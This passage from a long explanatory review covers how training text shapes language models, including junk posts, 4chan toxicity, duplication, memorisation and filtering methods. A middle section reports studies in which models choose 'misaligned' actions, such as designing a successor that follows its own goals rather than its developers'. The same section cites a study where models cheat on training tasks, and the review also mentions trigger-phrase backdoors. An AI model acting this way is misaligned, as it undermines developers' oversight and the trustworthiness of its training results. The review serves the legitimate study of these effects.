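| Psychopathy in a personality test | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The control column shows that further training on any of these posts made the model worse, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have exaggerated the effect of junk. The differences between the junk and control models on the reasoning and long-text tests are still large, and they grew fairly steadily as the junk share rose from 0% to 100%.

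Training on thousands of short posts may simply have taught the model to be brief, but that can't fully explain the "brain rot". In 84% of the reasoning failures after junk training, the model answered without writing out any reasoning first. Its poor answers to long texts also fit this explanation, since the junk posts were under 30 tokens long. But when Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the gap in reasoning was even larger, with scores of 70.7 after unpopular posts and 54.1 after popular ones.

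The personality scores are much less convincing. With 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% junk, the psychopathy score was 39.7, 39.3, 29.4, 74.1 and 75.7. Under the second definition of junk, the score was lowest, at 9.3, when 80% of the posts were junk. The scores seem to vary unpredictably with small changes in the mixture, so they are poor evidence that junk posts gave the model a nasty character.

Xing and colleagues argue that their result is more than "garbage in, garbage out", because popularity is not a measure of quality and the experiment identified a specific kind of harmful text. This is reasonable but incomplete, since the model presumably learned from the wording of the posts and not from their like counts. Popularity must therefore reflect some difference in style or subject that the experiment has not isolated.

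The training method also matters. After their original training had ended, the models trained only on tweets, about 1.2 million tokens in total, whereas a normal corpus would spread the same posts among billions of other pages. Under the second definition, mixing in just 20% control posts was enough to restore the reasoning score, which suggests that ordinary mixed text offers some protection. A revised version of the paper describes the work as a pilot study and limits its claims to Twitter data and the models tested.

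### Toxic text from 4chan

Developers often remove insulting or hateful pages because a model trained on them writes more of the same. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a toxicity filter that removed about 9% of the Pile lowered a combined measure of toxic output by 18%, but it also lowered the model's ability to recognise toxic text, though only by about 1%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the opposite change in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained two models for each mixture and tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic.

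This table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' replies to one set of prompts:

| Method of reducing toxicity | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

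The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every method worked better on that model. Steering, the technique behind the "wedding" vector described earlier, improved the most.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers in its vectors, so some of their directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

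E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, for all j other than i

Each v is a vector of length 1. Suppose toxicity has the direction (0, 1) and slang has (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.8, so pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from slang. If slang had the direction (1, 0), the push would not affect slang.

In a tiny artificial network, patterns with few training examples overlapped more than the rest, and adding examples reduced the overlap. The larger models provided indirect evidence for this effect. Simple classifiers identified toxic text from a model's internal activity slightly more accurately when 25% of its training text came from 4chan, and they were especially accurate when they used activity from a few parts of that model.

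Strong steering did some harm, raising error on ordinary text to 3.23 in the model trained with 4chan text, compared with 2.88 in the model trained without it. A fairer comparison is between weak steering of the model trained with 4chan text and medium steering of the one trained without it. Here the model trained with 4chan text had both a lower toxicity score (16.3 versus 28.3) and a lower error (2.65 versus 2.72).

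The best share of 4chan text was about 10% for steering and 10% to 15% for training on preferred replies. Those figures may not apply to larger models or other forums, and an automated service produced all the toxicity scores. The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens rather than 20.1 billion. The study provides no evidence about names that appeared in the abuse, and a model could learn to suppress insults in general while still associating someone's surname with them.

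### How the text portrays AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed how the training text portrayed artificial intelligence. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be shut down. The team wanted to know whether a model trained on such text would make similar choices when told it was an AI assistant.

One experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary web text, and the second used web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations, and for the other, they described AI systems behaving well.

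The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One asks an AI to design its successor and lets it choose whether the successor will follow the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios taken from articles, with thousands of documents for each, but not those taken from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the bad, or "misaligned", action:

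| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the better evidence, because the models had not read thousands of documents about those exact scenarios. It shows a large effect from positive text and none from the extra negative text. The ordinary text may already have contained so many stories about dangerous AI that adding more changed little.

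A model would score 50% by guessing, so the 45% scored by the model trained on ordinary text doesn't show a strong tendency to misbehave. The positive documents gave the model a clear preference for good behaviour, which is easier to establish than the paper's suggestion that discussion of AI makes models misbehave.

Other work gives some support for the negative effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that documents describing language models as prone to cheating on their training tasks made a model cheat more, while documents claiming the opposite made it cheat less.

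Tice and colleagues could do only one training run for each condition. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting over many steps, so the experiment shows what the models predict an AI assistant would do more than what the models themselves would do with real tools.

### What survives later training

Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow requests. The gibberish and company experiments changed a model's original training text, and later training could in principle remove the effects. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, but the rate varied with how they had inserted the examples. They did not test whether the switch survived the training that turns a model into an assistant.

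In the company experiment, Graf and colleagues tuned their models on ordinary chat and safety conversations without slanted text. At the highest rate, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%. Part of this drop may come from the test, since the tuned models received the questions in a different chat format. Slanted texts without speaker labels had almost no effect on the two largest models after tuning.

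Junk training was harder to undo. Xing and colleagues then trained Llama 3 on almost five times as many tokens of instruction data as junk, but even the best repaired version remained 17.3 points below the original model on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts. About 5 points of the first gap and 4 of the second would also have appeared after training on the control posts. The instruction data was general, so more targeted training might have worked better.

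The effect of the positive documents also lasted. After identical further training, and when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on negative documents was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier for later training to target, which is similar to the explanation for the 4chan result.

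*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives one possible reason for the lasting effect. It describes later training as assembling an assistant out of characters the model has already learned, so text about well-behaved AI would supply a better character to start from. The timing of that text made little difference. When Tice and colleagues added the positive documents only in the last 1% of the original training, 15.2% of the tuned models' choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout.

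A newer experiment makes this persistence look fragile. For *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about fictional AI clerks who assign crews to trading ships. In one set of documents, the clerks followed a charter of fairness rules, and in the other, they chose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer, and tested them on cases where the answers differed.

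The largest model usually followed the approach it had read about, choosing the charter's crew 90% of the time or the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the tuning examples, or 2%, to favour the other approach, those rates fell to 13% and 46% respectively. The model trained on the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

Most conditions had only one run and the task is artificial, but the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss. It suggests that descriptions in the training text can determine how a model behaves when later examples are ambiguous, while a few direct counterexamples can override those descriptions. Results from companies are also mixed. Baines and colleagues report that researchers at OpenAI found such effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning, while researchers at Anthropic found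 that some persisted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

The experiments can be sorted as follows:

| Experiment | What the change was tied to | Effect of later training |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrases | One string | Clean text weakened it slowly |
| Slanted company text | A company's name | Most of it disappeared |
| Junk posts | Nothing specific | Much of the damage remained |
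| 4chan text | Toxicity in general | Became easier to remove |
| Portrayal of AI | One subject | Positive effect remained |
| Fictional clerks | One task | A few contrary examples reversed or weakened it |

Rare usernames fall somewhere between trigger phrases and company names. Questions about companies resemble the conversations used for tuning, which may be why general tuning removed most of the slant. Strange trigger phrases do not resemble those conversations, and Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which gibberish behaviour survived two stages of tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Usernames from a counting forum would also rarely appear in tuning data, so their associations may well last longer than a preference for Boeing.

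## Repeated text, memorisation and repetition loops

A string can also cause problems by occurring too often. Scraped text contains three kinds of repetition. Websites copy whole documents from each other, as when dozens of newspapers print the same agency story. Programs fill in templates, producing thousands of pages that differ only in a place name or a date. A single document can also contain the same string hundreds of times, like the runs of "ÃÂ" in old comments on the Internet Archive.

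These kinds of repetition multiply each other. Suppose 50 websites carry a leaderboard page that contains one username 200 times. On 30 of them the page is identical, and each of the other 20 has its own date at the top. A model that goes through the corpus twice reads the name this many times:

| Pages left in the corpus | Calculation | Times the model reads the name |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 200 × 50 × 2 | 20,000 |
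| One identical page and the 20 dated ones | 200 × 21 × 2 | 8,400 |
| One page | 200 × 1 × 2 | 400 |

Repeats of a name within a page probably teach the model less than copies of the page do. If each page is in a separate batch, the name's input embedding gets 100 updates in the first row and only two in the last. After the name has appeared a few times on a page, the model can also copy it from earlier in the text and give it a high probability, so later occurrences hardly change the output vector.

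### Duplicates in C4 and other corpora

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, measured duplication in four common corpora. They searched for near-duplicate documents and for passages of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in more than one document.

| Corpus | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in exact repeats |
|---|---|---|
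| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

One clumsy 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, a total of 3.7 million words. Most groups of near-duplicate pages were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 pages, and the largest had 250,933.

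The developers of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates. C4's developers had deleted repeated paragraphs only if they matched exactly, and much of the repetition that remained was computer-generated text with small changes. For example, two C4 pages advertise flights with the airline Condor in almost the same words, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. RealNews's developers had compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so a news agency story republished with a different opening would have counted as new.

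Raw web text contains many duplicate documents. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model of the same name, reports that removing exact duplicates alone cut the corpus by about 17%, to 40.21 billion documents.

### Copies and verbatim output

To see what the duplicates did, Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and two on deduplicated versions. Each model wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of their tokens that belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training text:

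| Training text | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

The exact method has an advantage in this test because it removes repeated passages of the same length as those the test counts. But removing near-duplicate documents worked almost as well, so the choice of test can't explain much of the drop. The model copied more from the deduplicated text after it had read every passage twice. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text.

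In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) measured how copying depends on the number of duplicates. They generated text from several models and counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training text appeared in it. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training text appeared about 1,000 times as often in the output as one that occurred once. If the output frequency is proportional to a power of the number of copies, that power is about 3 (10³ = 1,000), and a sequence with two copies would appear about eight times as often as one with a single copy.

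The models still produced these sequences much less often than the sequences occurred in the training text. But the steep rise explains why deduplication is so effective. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts from each of two models trained by Lee's team. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences, while the one trained without exact repeats reproduced 68,090, about 5% as many.

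The rise cannot continue indefinitely. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave ordinary left-to-right models the openings of book excerpts repeated in their training text. The amount of text the models continued correctly grew only with the logarithm of the number of repeats, then levelled off. This test is easier than reproducing an excerpt without a prompt, because the model doesn't have to produce the opening itself.

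A model may reproduce a passage even if it occurs only once in the training text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 texts that the open model Comma generated without a prompt, each containing at least 50 copied tokens. The first 50 tokens of the copied passage occurred at least 100 times in the training text in 40% of cases, and only once in 18%. Most text in a corpus occurs only once, so 18% is still a small share.

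Some of those cases may not be memorisation. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, notes that passages a model seems to have memorised after one reading are often templates it has reconstructed. A model that has read thousands of flight advertisements could write the one for Halifax to Basel correctly without having memorised that page.

### Copies with small changes

Near-copies of a passage strengthen a model's memorisation of it almost as much as exact copies do. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by inserting ten versions of a passage of about 100 tokens into a model's training text, then measuring how reliably the model's predictions revealed that it had read the passage. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certain detection.

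| Versions in the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One copy | 0.59 |

Repeated text was still memorised more strongly than text that appeared once, even with a third of its tokens replaced. According to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Shilov and colleagues estimated in a later version of their study that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

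This matters for semantic drift as well as for copying. If spammers posted the same accusation about a software developer 500 times, changing a few words each time, exact deduplication would leave nearly all the posts in the corpus. The model would probably learn the accusation almost as well as from 500 identical posts.

Translations can have a similar effect. The developers of the multilingual model TildeOpen tested whether it could reproduce documents from the end of its training data. One document they flagged as possibly memorised was a long medical text in Estonian. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the text occurred three times in the Estonian data, twice in the data that paired languages, and again in translation. Paraphrases may also count as duplicates for some models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning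 in different words lead to the same training updates.

### Damage to the whole model

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting unseen text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new, and the other 10% came from a small pool used repeatedly. The pool could be 1% of the total used 10 times, for example, or 0.01% used 1,000 times.

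Repetition did the most damage when the pool of repeated text was of intermediate size. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a model half its size. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a tiny pool takes up little of a model's capacity and a large one is too big to memorise, while memorising an intermediate one uses capacity that the model needs for other text. The damage peaked where the models could predict the repeated text almost perfectly, which supports this explanation.

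The repeated training data harmed copying the most. The researchers tested copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, repeated 11 times in a row. When repeated data made up 3% of the training tokens and was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the same models did as well as models at most 15% smaller. The repeated data also weakened the models' induction heads, which are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

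A general weakness at copying is unlikely to explain why models fail to repeat glitch tokens, because it would affect other strings too, and GPT-J copied nonsense strings perfectly.

Hernandez and colleagues gave models of every size the same amount of text, so the small ones had far more text per parameter than the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, avoided this by scaling the text with the model. In their standard runs, a model with N parameters trained on 20N tokens. Repeats again made up 10% of these, so if the model reads each repeated document R times, the pool contains

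0.1 × 20N / R = 2N / R tokens

A model with 344 million parameters performed worst when it was trained about 155 times on a pool of 4.4 million tokens. A model with 34 million parameters performed worst when it was trained about 1,400 times on only 49,000 tokens. For larger models, the most damage therefore came from repeating more text fewer times.

The increase in error was between 1% and 4.2% in the worst cases. Error falls so slowly with more training that even this small increase represents a lot of wasted computation. The larger model did only as well as one trained with 67% of the computation and no repeated text. For the smaller model, the figure was 81%. These percentages are rough because they rely on a curve fitted to six models.

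The trend cannot hold for the largest models either, because the formula that Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted would put the worst case for a model with about 62 billion parameters at a single reading, which is no repetition at all. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) provides independent evidence that larger models are more sensitive to repetition. It examined models trained on a whole corpus several times, and found that the harm from each extra reading grew faster in larger models and with less unique text.

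### Repetition loops

Models sometimes write the same phrase over and over. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation for these loops, one of which is that models learn repetition from repetitive training text. In a 2023 experiment it reports, researchers trained GPT-2 models on texts sorted by how repetitive they were. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output.

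The other explanation is that loops come from how the trained network works. A model that can copy from earlier text assigns a higher probability to a phrase once it has written it, and each repeat makes the next more likely. If the model gives a probability of 99% to every token that continues the loop, it never leaves the loop at temperature 0. With random sampling, the chance that it leaves within 100 tokens is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

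The two explanations are hard to separate because models learn to copy from repetition. The same paper cites Aoyama and Wilcox, who found that induction heads form only if pairs of words recur often enough in the training text. Some repetition within documents thus seems necessary for models to learn to copy, but training on the same documents too many times damages this ability.

Loops became less common as models grew and their instruction data improved, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that they returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. These loops can occur without a rare token or bad web text. The paper suggests that these models' training examples help cause the loops because they contain many cycles of checking and starting again.

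### Long runs of one token

A long run of one token can disrupt a model's output even if the token is as common as "the". When users ask them to repeat a word many times, some models begin correctly and then switch to unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to attention. Attention is the step in which a model updates each token's vector with a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it.

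Models usually give the first token in a text far more weight than its content justifies. Researchers call such a position an attention sink, and it seems to help models write fluently by absorbing attention that isn't needed elsewhere. To create the sink, the model has to recognise which token is first:

1. The first token has nothing before it, so its average contains only its own information. In LLaMA-2, the other tokens mostly attend to tokens unlike themselves.
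2. This difference marks the first token, and one or two "sink neurons" in an early layer respond by making its vector very long.
3. The long vector attracts attention in later layers.

The first step fails on a run of identical tokens, because the average of identical items is the same as a single item. Suppose a prompt has four tokens of instructions followed by n copies of "poem", and the last copy gives equal weight to every token. The instructions then receive 4 / (4 + n) of the weight, which is 50% for 4 copies, 3.8% for 100 and 0.4% for 1,000. With enough copies, the result is almost the same as for a single "poem" on its own, so the model treats the later copies as first tokens too. Position information does not prevent this, because it affects only the weights, not the items being averaged.

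Yona and colleagues proved that the difference approaches zero as the run of repeated tokens gets longer. They also found that switching off the sink neurons shortened the vectors of both the first token and the repeated ones. The effect appeared after about 450 repeats in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3. The explanation is incomplete, since repeating some tokens, such as "dust", did not create sinks in LLaMA-2, and the first layer of the other models works differently. Repeated input has also led some models to output parts of their training text.

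Glitch tokens differ from repeated tokens because a single one is enough to cause an error. The repeated-token effect doesn't depend on a shortage of training, and the explanation doesn't require the training text to contain long runs of repeated tokens.

### Repeated strings and unstable training

Long runs of repeated text can also cause problems during training. A model's error can jump suddenly, which developers call a loss spike. The gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the error on the current batch is to small changes in the model's weights, can spike too. The Allen Institute for AI encountered such spikes when it trained an earlier version of OLMo. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, examined the batches where the spikes occurred and found many documents with long repeated sequences.

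The link between repeated sequences and gradient spikes was inconsistent. A sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a smaller one, or stop causing it when the developers shuffled the data. Sequences linked to a spike also occurred in batches without one. Walsh and colleagues therefore tested the effect of ignoring all such text, which they defined as any sequence of 1 to 13 tokens that occurs at least 32 times in a row. A training run that ignored these sequences had far fewer gradient spikes than one that didn't, though some remained.

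That definition covers the "ÃÂ" runs but not a counting thread, where a username appears with a different number each time. The state that Yona and colleagues describe may contribute to the spikes, since a run of one token in the training text should also produce that state. Neither paper tests this.

Later work supports a limited role for repeated text. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a detailed record of one training run, reports that the training program limited the size of the update in only 0.16% of steps after the start. Its developers think the batches in those steps may have contained unusually few different tokens, but the figures alone are not enough to confirm this. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped the batches that triggered spikes in small models and restored the optimizer's earlier state. The spikes came back later with other batches, so the model must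 also have been in a vulnerable state.

In OLMo, large gradient spikes often came before loss spikes, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) found that the gradient norm gave little warning in a group of newer models.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

An error in a scanned page can become an accepted phrase if enough later texts repeat it. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. The phrase arose when software digitising biology papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns. Nearly 70 years after the papers appeared, it turned up in research from Iran. The researchers probably meant scanning electron microscopy, a common way of imaging very small things. According to Gizmodo, the likely reason for the mistake is that the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

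The Conversation's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025) calls "vegetative electron microscopy" a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. The research team gave several models excerpts from the original papers to continue. Newer models reliably supplied the nonsense phrase, but GPT-2 and BERT did not. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not*, team member Kevin Witzenberger dates the change to GPT-3. The team thinks the models picked up the phrase from Common Crawl, which was in GPT-3's training data but not GPT-2's. The phrase also appeared in output from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

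Common Crawl is a plausible source, but GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training data from that of model size. Asking a model to continue the original papers is also a narrow test, because a model could have memorised the faulty scan without ever using the phrase in an ordinary conversation about microscopes.

None of the words in the phrase is rare, so a search for under-trained tokens would not find it. Developers could delete every page that contains the phrase, but this would also delete articles explaining the mistake, according to the account the team published at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

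## Curating the text, matching the tokenizer and repairing the model

Developers can deal with odd strings in the training text, in the tokenizer or in the finished model. Cleaning the text can keep a model from learning a string's meaning from a few strange pages, or from training on the same passage thousands of times. But it can't remove a token from an existing vocabulary, so developers who clean the training text but keep a tokenizer built from the raw text create more under-trained tokens.

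### Extraction and broken characters

Page code such as "inventoryQuantity" enters a corpus when an extractor fails to remove it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they made FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They tested each step by training small models that differed only in their training text. Extracting text from the original HTML with trafilatura produced better models than using Common Crawl's ready-made text (WET) files, which kept too many menus.

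Stricter extraction also loses text that people want. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extractors, measured both kinds of error:

| Extractor | Wanted passages kept | Unwanted passages let through |
|---|---|---|
| rs-trafilatura | 75.6% | 9.6% |
| Resiliparse | 74.5% | 22.8% |
| Trafilatura | 69.5% | 6.6% |
| Goose3 | about 50% | 2.4% |

Goose3 would probably have kept most shop fields out of GPT-2's vocabulary, but at the price of half the content.

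The losses are worst for tables. Li and colleagues compared three extractors on the same raw pages, training models on a mixture in which a fifth of the text came from pages with tables. On questions about tables, the model scored 11.9% with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. A model trained without those pages scored 1.1%, so jusText had removed nearly everything useful from them.

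Li and colleagues suggest running several extractors and keeping every page that survives filtering with at least one of them. This increased the amount of text by up to 71% without lowering scores on standard benchmarks. It also makes the corpus less dependent on any one extractor. In 7.6% of the larger web domains, at least 80% of the surviving pages came from a single extractor, so a developer who used a different one would have lost most of the site's surviving pages.

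Programs also have to turn bytes into characters, and mistakes at that stage produced the "ÃÂ" tokens. Reversing the mistake often repairs the text. For example, é is stored in UTF-8 as the bytes C3 A9, which a program using Latin-1 reads as "Ã©". Encoding "Ã©" as Latin-1 recovers the two bytes, and decoding them as UTF-8 gives é.

This doesn't work for the long runs in old comments on the Internet Archive, because some program had already deleted the invisible control characters between the letters. Without them, "ÃÂ" becomes the bytes C3 C2, which are not valid UTF-8. Developers therefore need to repair encodings before they strip control characters. If a run arrives with those characters missing, they can only delete it.

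### Filters for junk and repetition

The developers of C4 dropped lines without closing punctuation and pages that contained a curly bracket, a common character in program code. They also dropped pages containing "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler. That rule would miss variants such as the mock-Latin variable name in StarCoder2's vocabulary, which has no spaces and misspells "ipsum" as "ipum".

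Penedo and colleagues measured how much text the C4 rules removed, along with three rules of their own:

| Rule | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| C4: drop lines without closing punctuation | about 30% |
| C4: word lengths | 4.3% |
| C4: drop pages with a curly bracket | 2.8% |
| C4: all rules except closing punctuation | about 7% |
| FineWeb: at most 12% of lines end in punctuation | 10.14% |
| FineWeb: repeated lines hold at least 10% of the characters | 12.47% |
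| FineWeb: at least 67% of lines have fewer than 30 characters | 3.73% |

The punctuation rule raised scores more than any other single C4 rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending for a short description. But the other C4 rules together raised scores more than it did, while removing about a quarter as much text. Penedo and colleagues therefore left out the punctuation rule and added three milder rules of their own, which together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

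These rules would remove a counting thread. The line "SolidGoldMagikarp 1,234,567" has 27 characters and no closing punctuation, so a page of such lines fails two of FineWeb's three tests. Removing the page stops a model from learning the username from a long list of numbers, but it may also leave the model with hardly any examples of the username.

The FineWeb experiments could have had this problem too. Penedo and colleagues trained their test models with GPT-2's tokenizer, which has a token for " SolidGoldMagikarp" whether or not the filters removed the pages it came from. Their benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

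Spam written in normal sentences is harder to catch with rules about punctuation and line length. Zhang and colleagues audited Chinese corpora and found that even the most carefully curated ones shared many of the same polluted tokens, so the corpora's filters probably have similar gaps.

### Finding copies

Exact copies are the easiest to find. A program computes a hash of each page, a short code that depends on every character, and keeps one page for each code. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic web pages, reports that 786 million extracted documents contained only 111 million different texts. The corpus's developers recorded how often each text had been captured, so users can restore the original frequencies.

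Changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses a leaderboard page with a new date at the top. MinHash, a method from 1997, finds pages that are merely similar. FineWeb's version works as follows:

1. Split each page into overlapping runs of five words.
2. Turn every run into a number with a hash function and keep the smallest number. Repeat this with 112 different functions, which gives the page a signature of 112 numbers.
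3. Divide the signature into 14 groups of eight. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group.
4. Link matching pages into clusters and keep one page from each cluster at random.

The similarity of two pages, J, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together. It is also the chance that one hash function gives both pages the same smallest number. All eight numbers in a group therefore agree with probability J⁸, and the chance of a match in at least one of the 14 groups is

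1 − (1 − J⁸)^14

This is about 5% when J is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75 and more than 99.9% when it is 0.9.

MinHash often misses near-copies of short texts when the changes are scattered. Suppose a spammer posts a 100-word accusation, then reposts it with four well-separated words replaced. Each post has 96 runs of five words. The changes affect 20 of them, so the posts share 76 runs out of 116 different ones. J is then about 0.66, and the chance of a match is only 38%. Further versions with changes in other places would resemble each other even less. MinHash could therefore leave most of a harassment campaign in the corpus, even though models in the near-copy experiment described earlier memorised such versions almost as strongly as identical ones.

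Comparing every page with every other also takes a lot of memory. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) reports a peak of 1.4 terabytes for a corpus much smaller than FineWeb. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports a method that needs less memory. After removing exact copies, the developers divided 12.7 billion documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash within each part, which removed 24% of the documents.

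If they had distributed the documents at random, a page and its only near-copy would be in the same part about 3% of the time, so nearly all such pairs would survive. But a group of 5,000 near-identical pages would shrink to 32. The arrangement is good at removing mass-produced pages, which are the most likely to make a model learn a string through repetition.

MinHash also misses a passage that websites have pasted into otherwise different pages. For this, developers use a suffix array, a sorted list of every ending of the text. Take "buy cheap shoes now buy cheap hats". A program lists the text from each word to the end and puts the results in alphabetical order:

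| Order | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | buy cheap hats |
| 2 | 1 | buy cheap shoes now buy cheap hats |
| 3 | 6 | cheap hats |
| 4 | 2 | cheap shoes now buy cheap hats |
| 5 | 7 | hats |
| 6 | 4 | now buy cheap hats |
| 7 | 3 | shoes now buy cheap hats |

Repeated passages end up next to each other. The first two entries both begin with "buy cheap", so the program only has to compare neighbours to find the repeat. In practice, it works on tokens or bytes and ignores short repeats. Lee and colleagues set the minimum length at 50 tokens. The developers of Olmo 3 removed repeated boilerplate with a variant that tolerates small differences.

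*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) compared MinHash with the removal of exact repeated passages, using models with a billion parameters. Models trained after exact removal did better on benchmarks than those trained after MinHash alone, and combining the methods brought no significant further gain. The developers still ran MinHash first because it scales more easily and leaves less text for exact removal to process.

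Neither deduplication method affects a counting thread much. The number changes in every comment, so the thread contains few long passages that repeat exactly, and it may have no near-copy elsewhere. Developers also need a filter for repetition within a page.

### When removing more copies did not help

Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, expecting this to give the best corpus, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without deduplication. They started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, dropping pages that duplicated ones they had already kept. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens in total.

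To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication, and another on 171 billion tokens from the discarded part, after removing duplicates within it. The model trained on the discarded text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages, probably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the text left in the old snapshot came mostly from pages that soon went offline.

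Deduplicating each snapshot separately gave better results and left 20 trillion tokens. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm. Stricter deduplication could therefore increase the share of strange one-off pages, from which a model may learn a rare name.

Deduplicating each snapshot separately, however, could leave up to 96 copies of a page that stayed online throughout. If that page accused someone of fraud, the model would be trained on the accusation far more often than on a recent correction. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual successor to FineWeb that keeps one page from each cluster of duplicates and records the cluster's size, which determines how often the page is repeated in training. This controlled repetition helped even in languages where deduplication brought little or no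 improvement.

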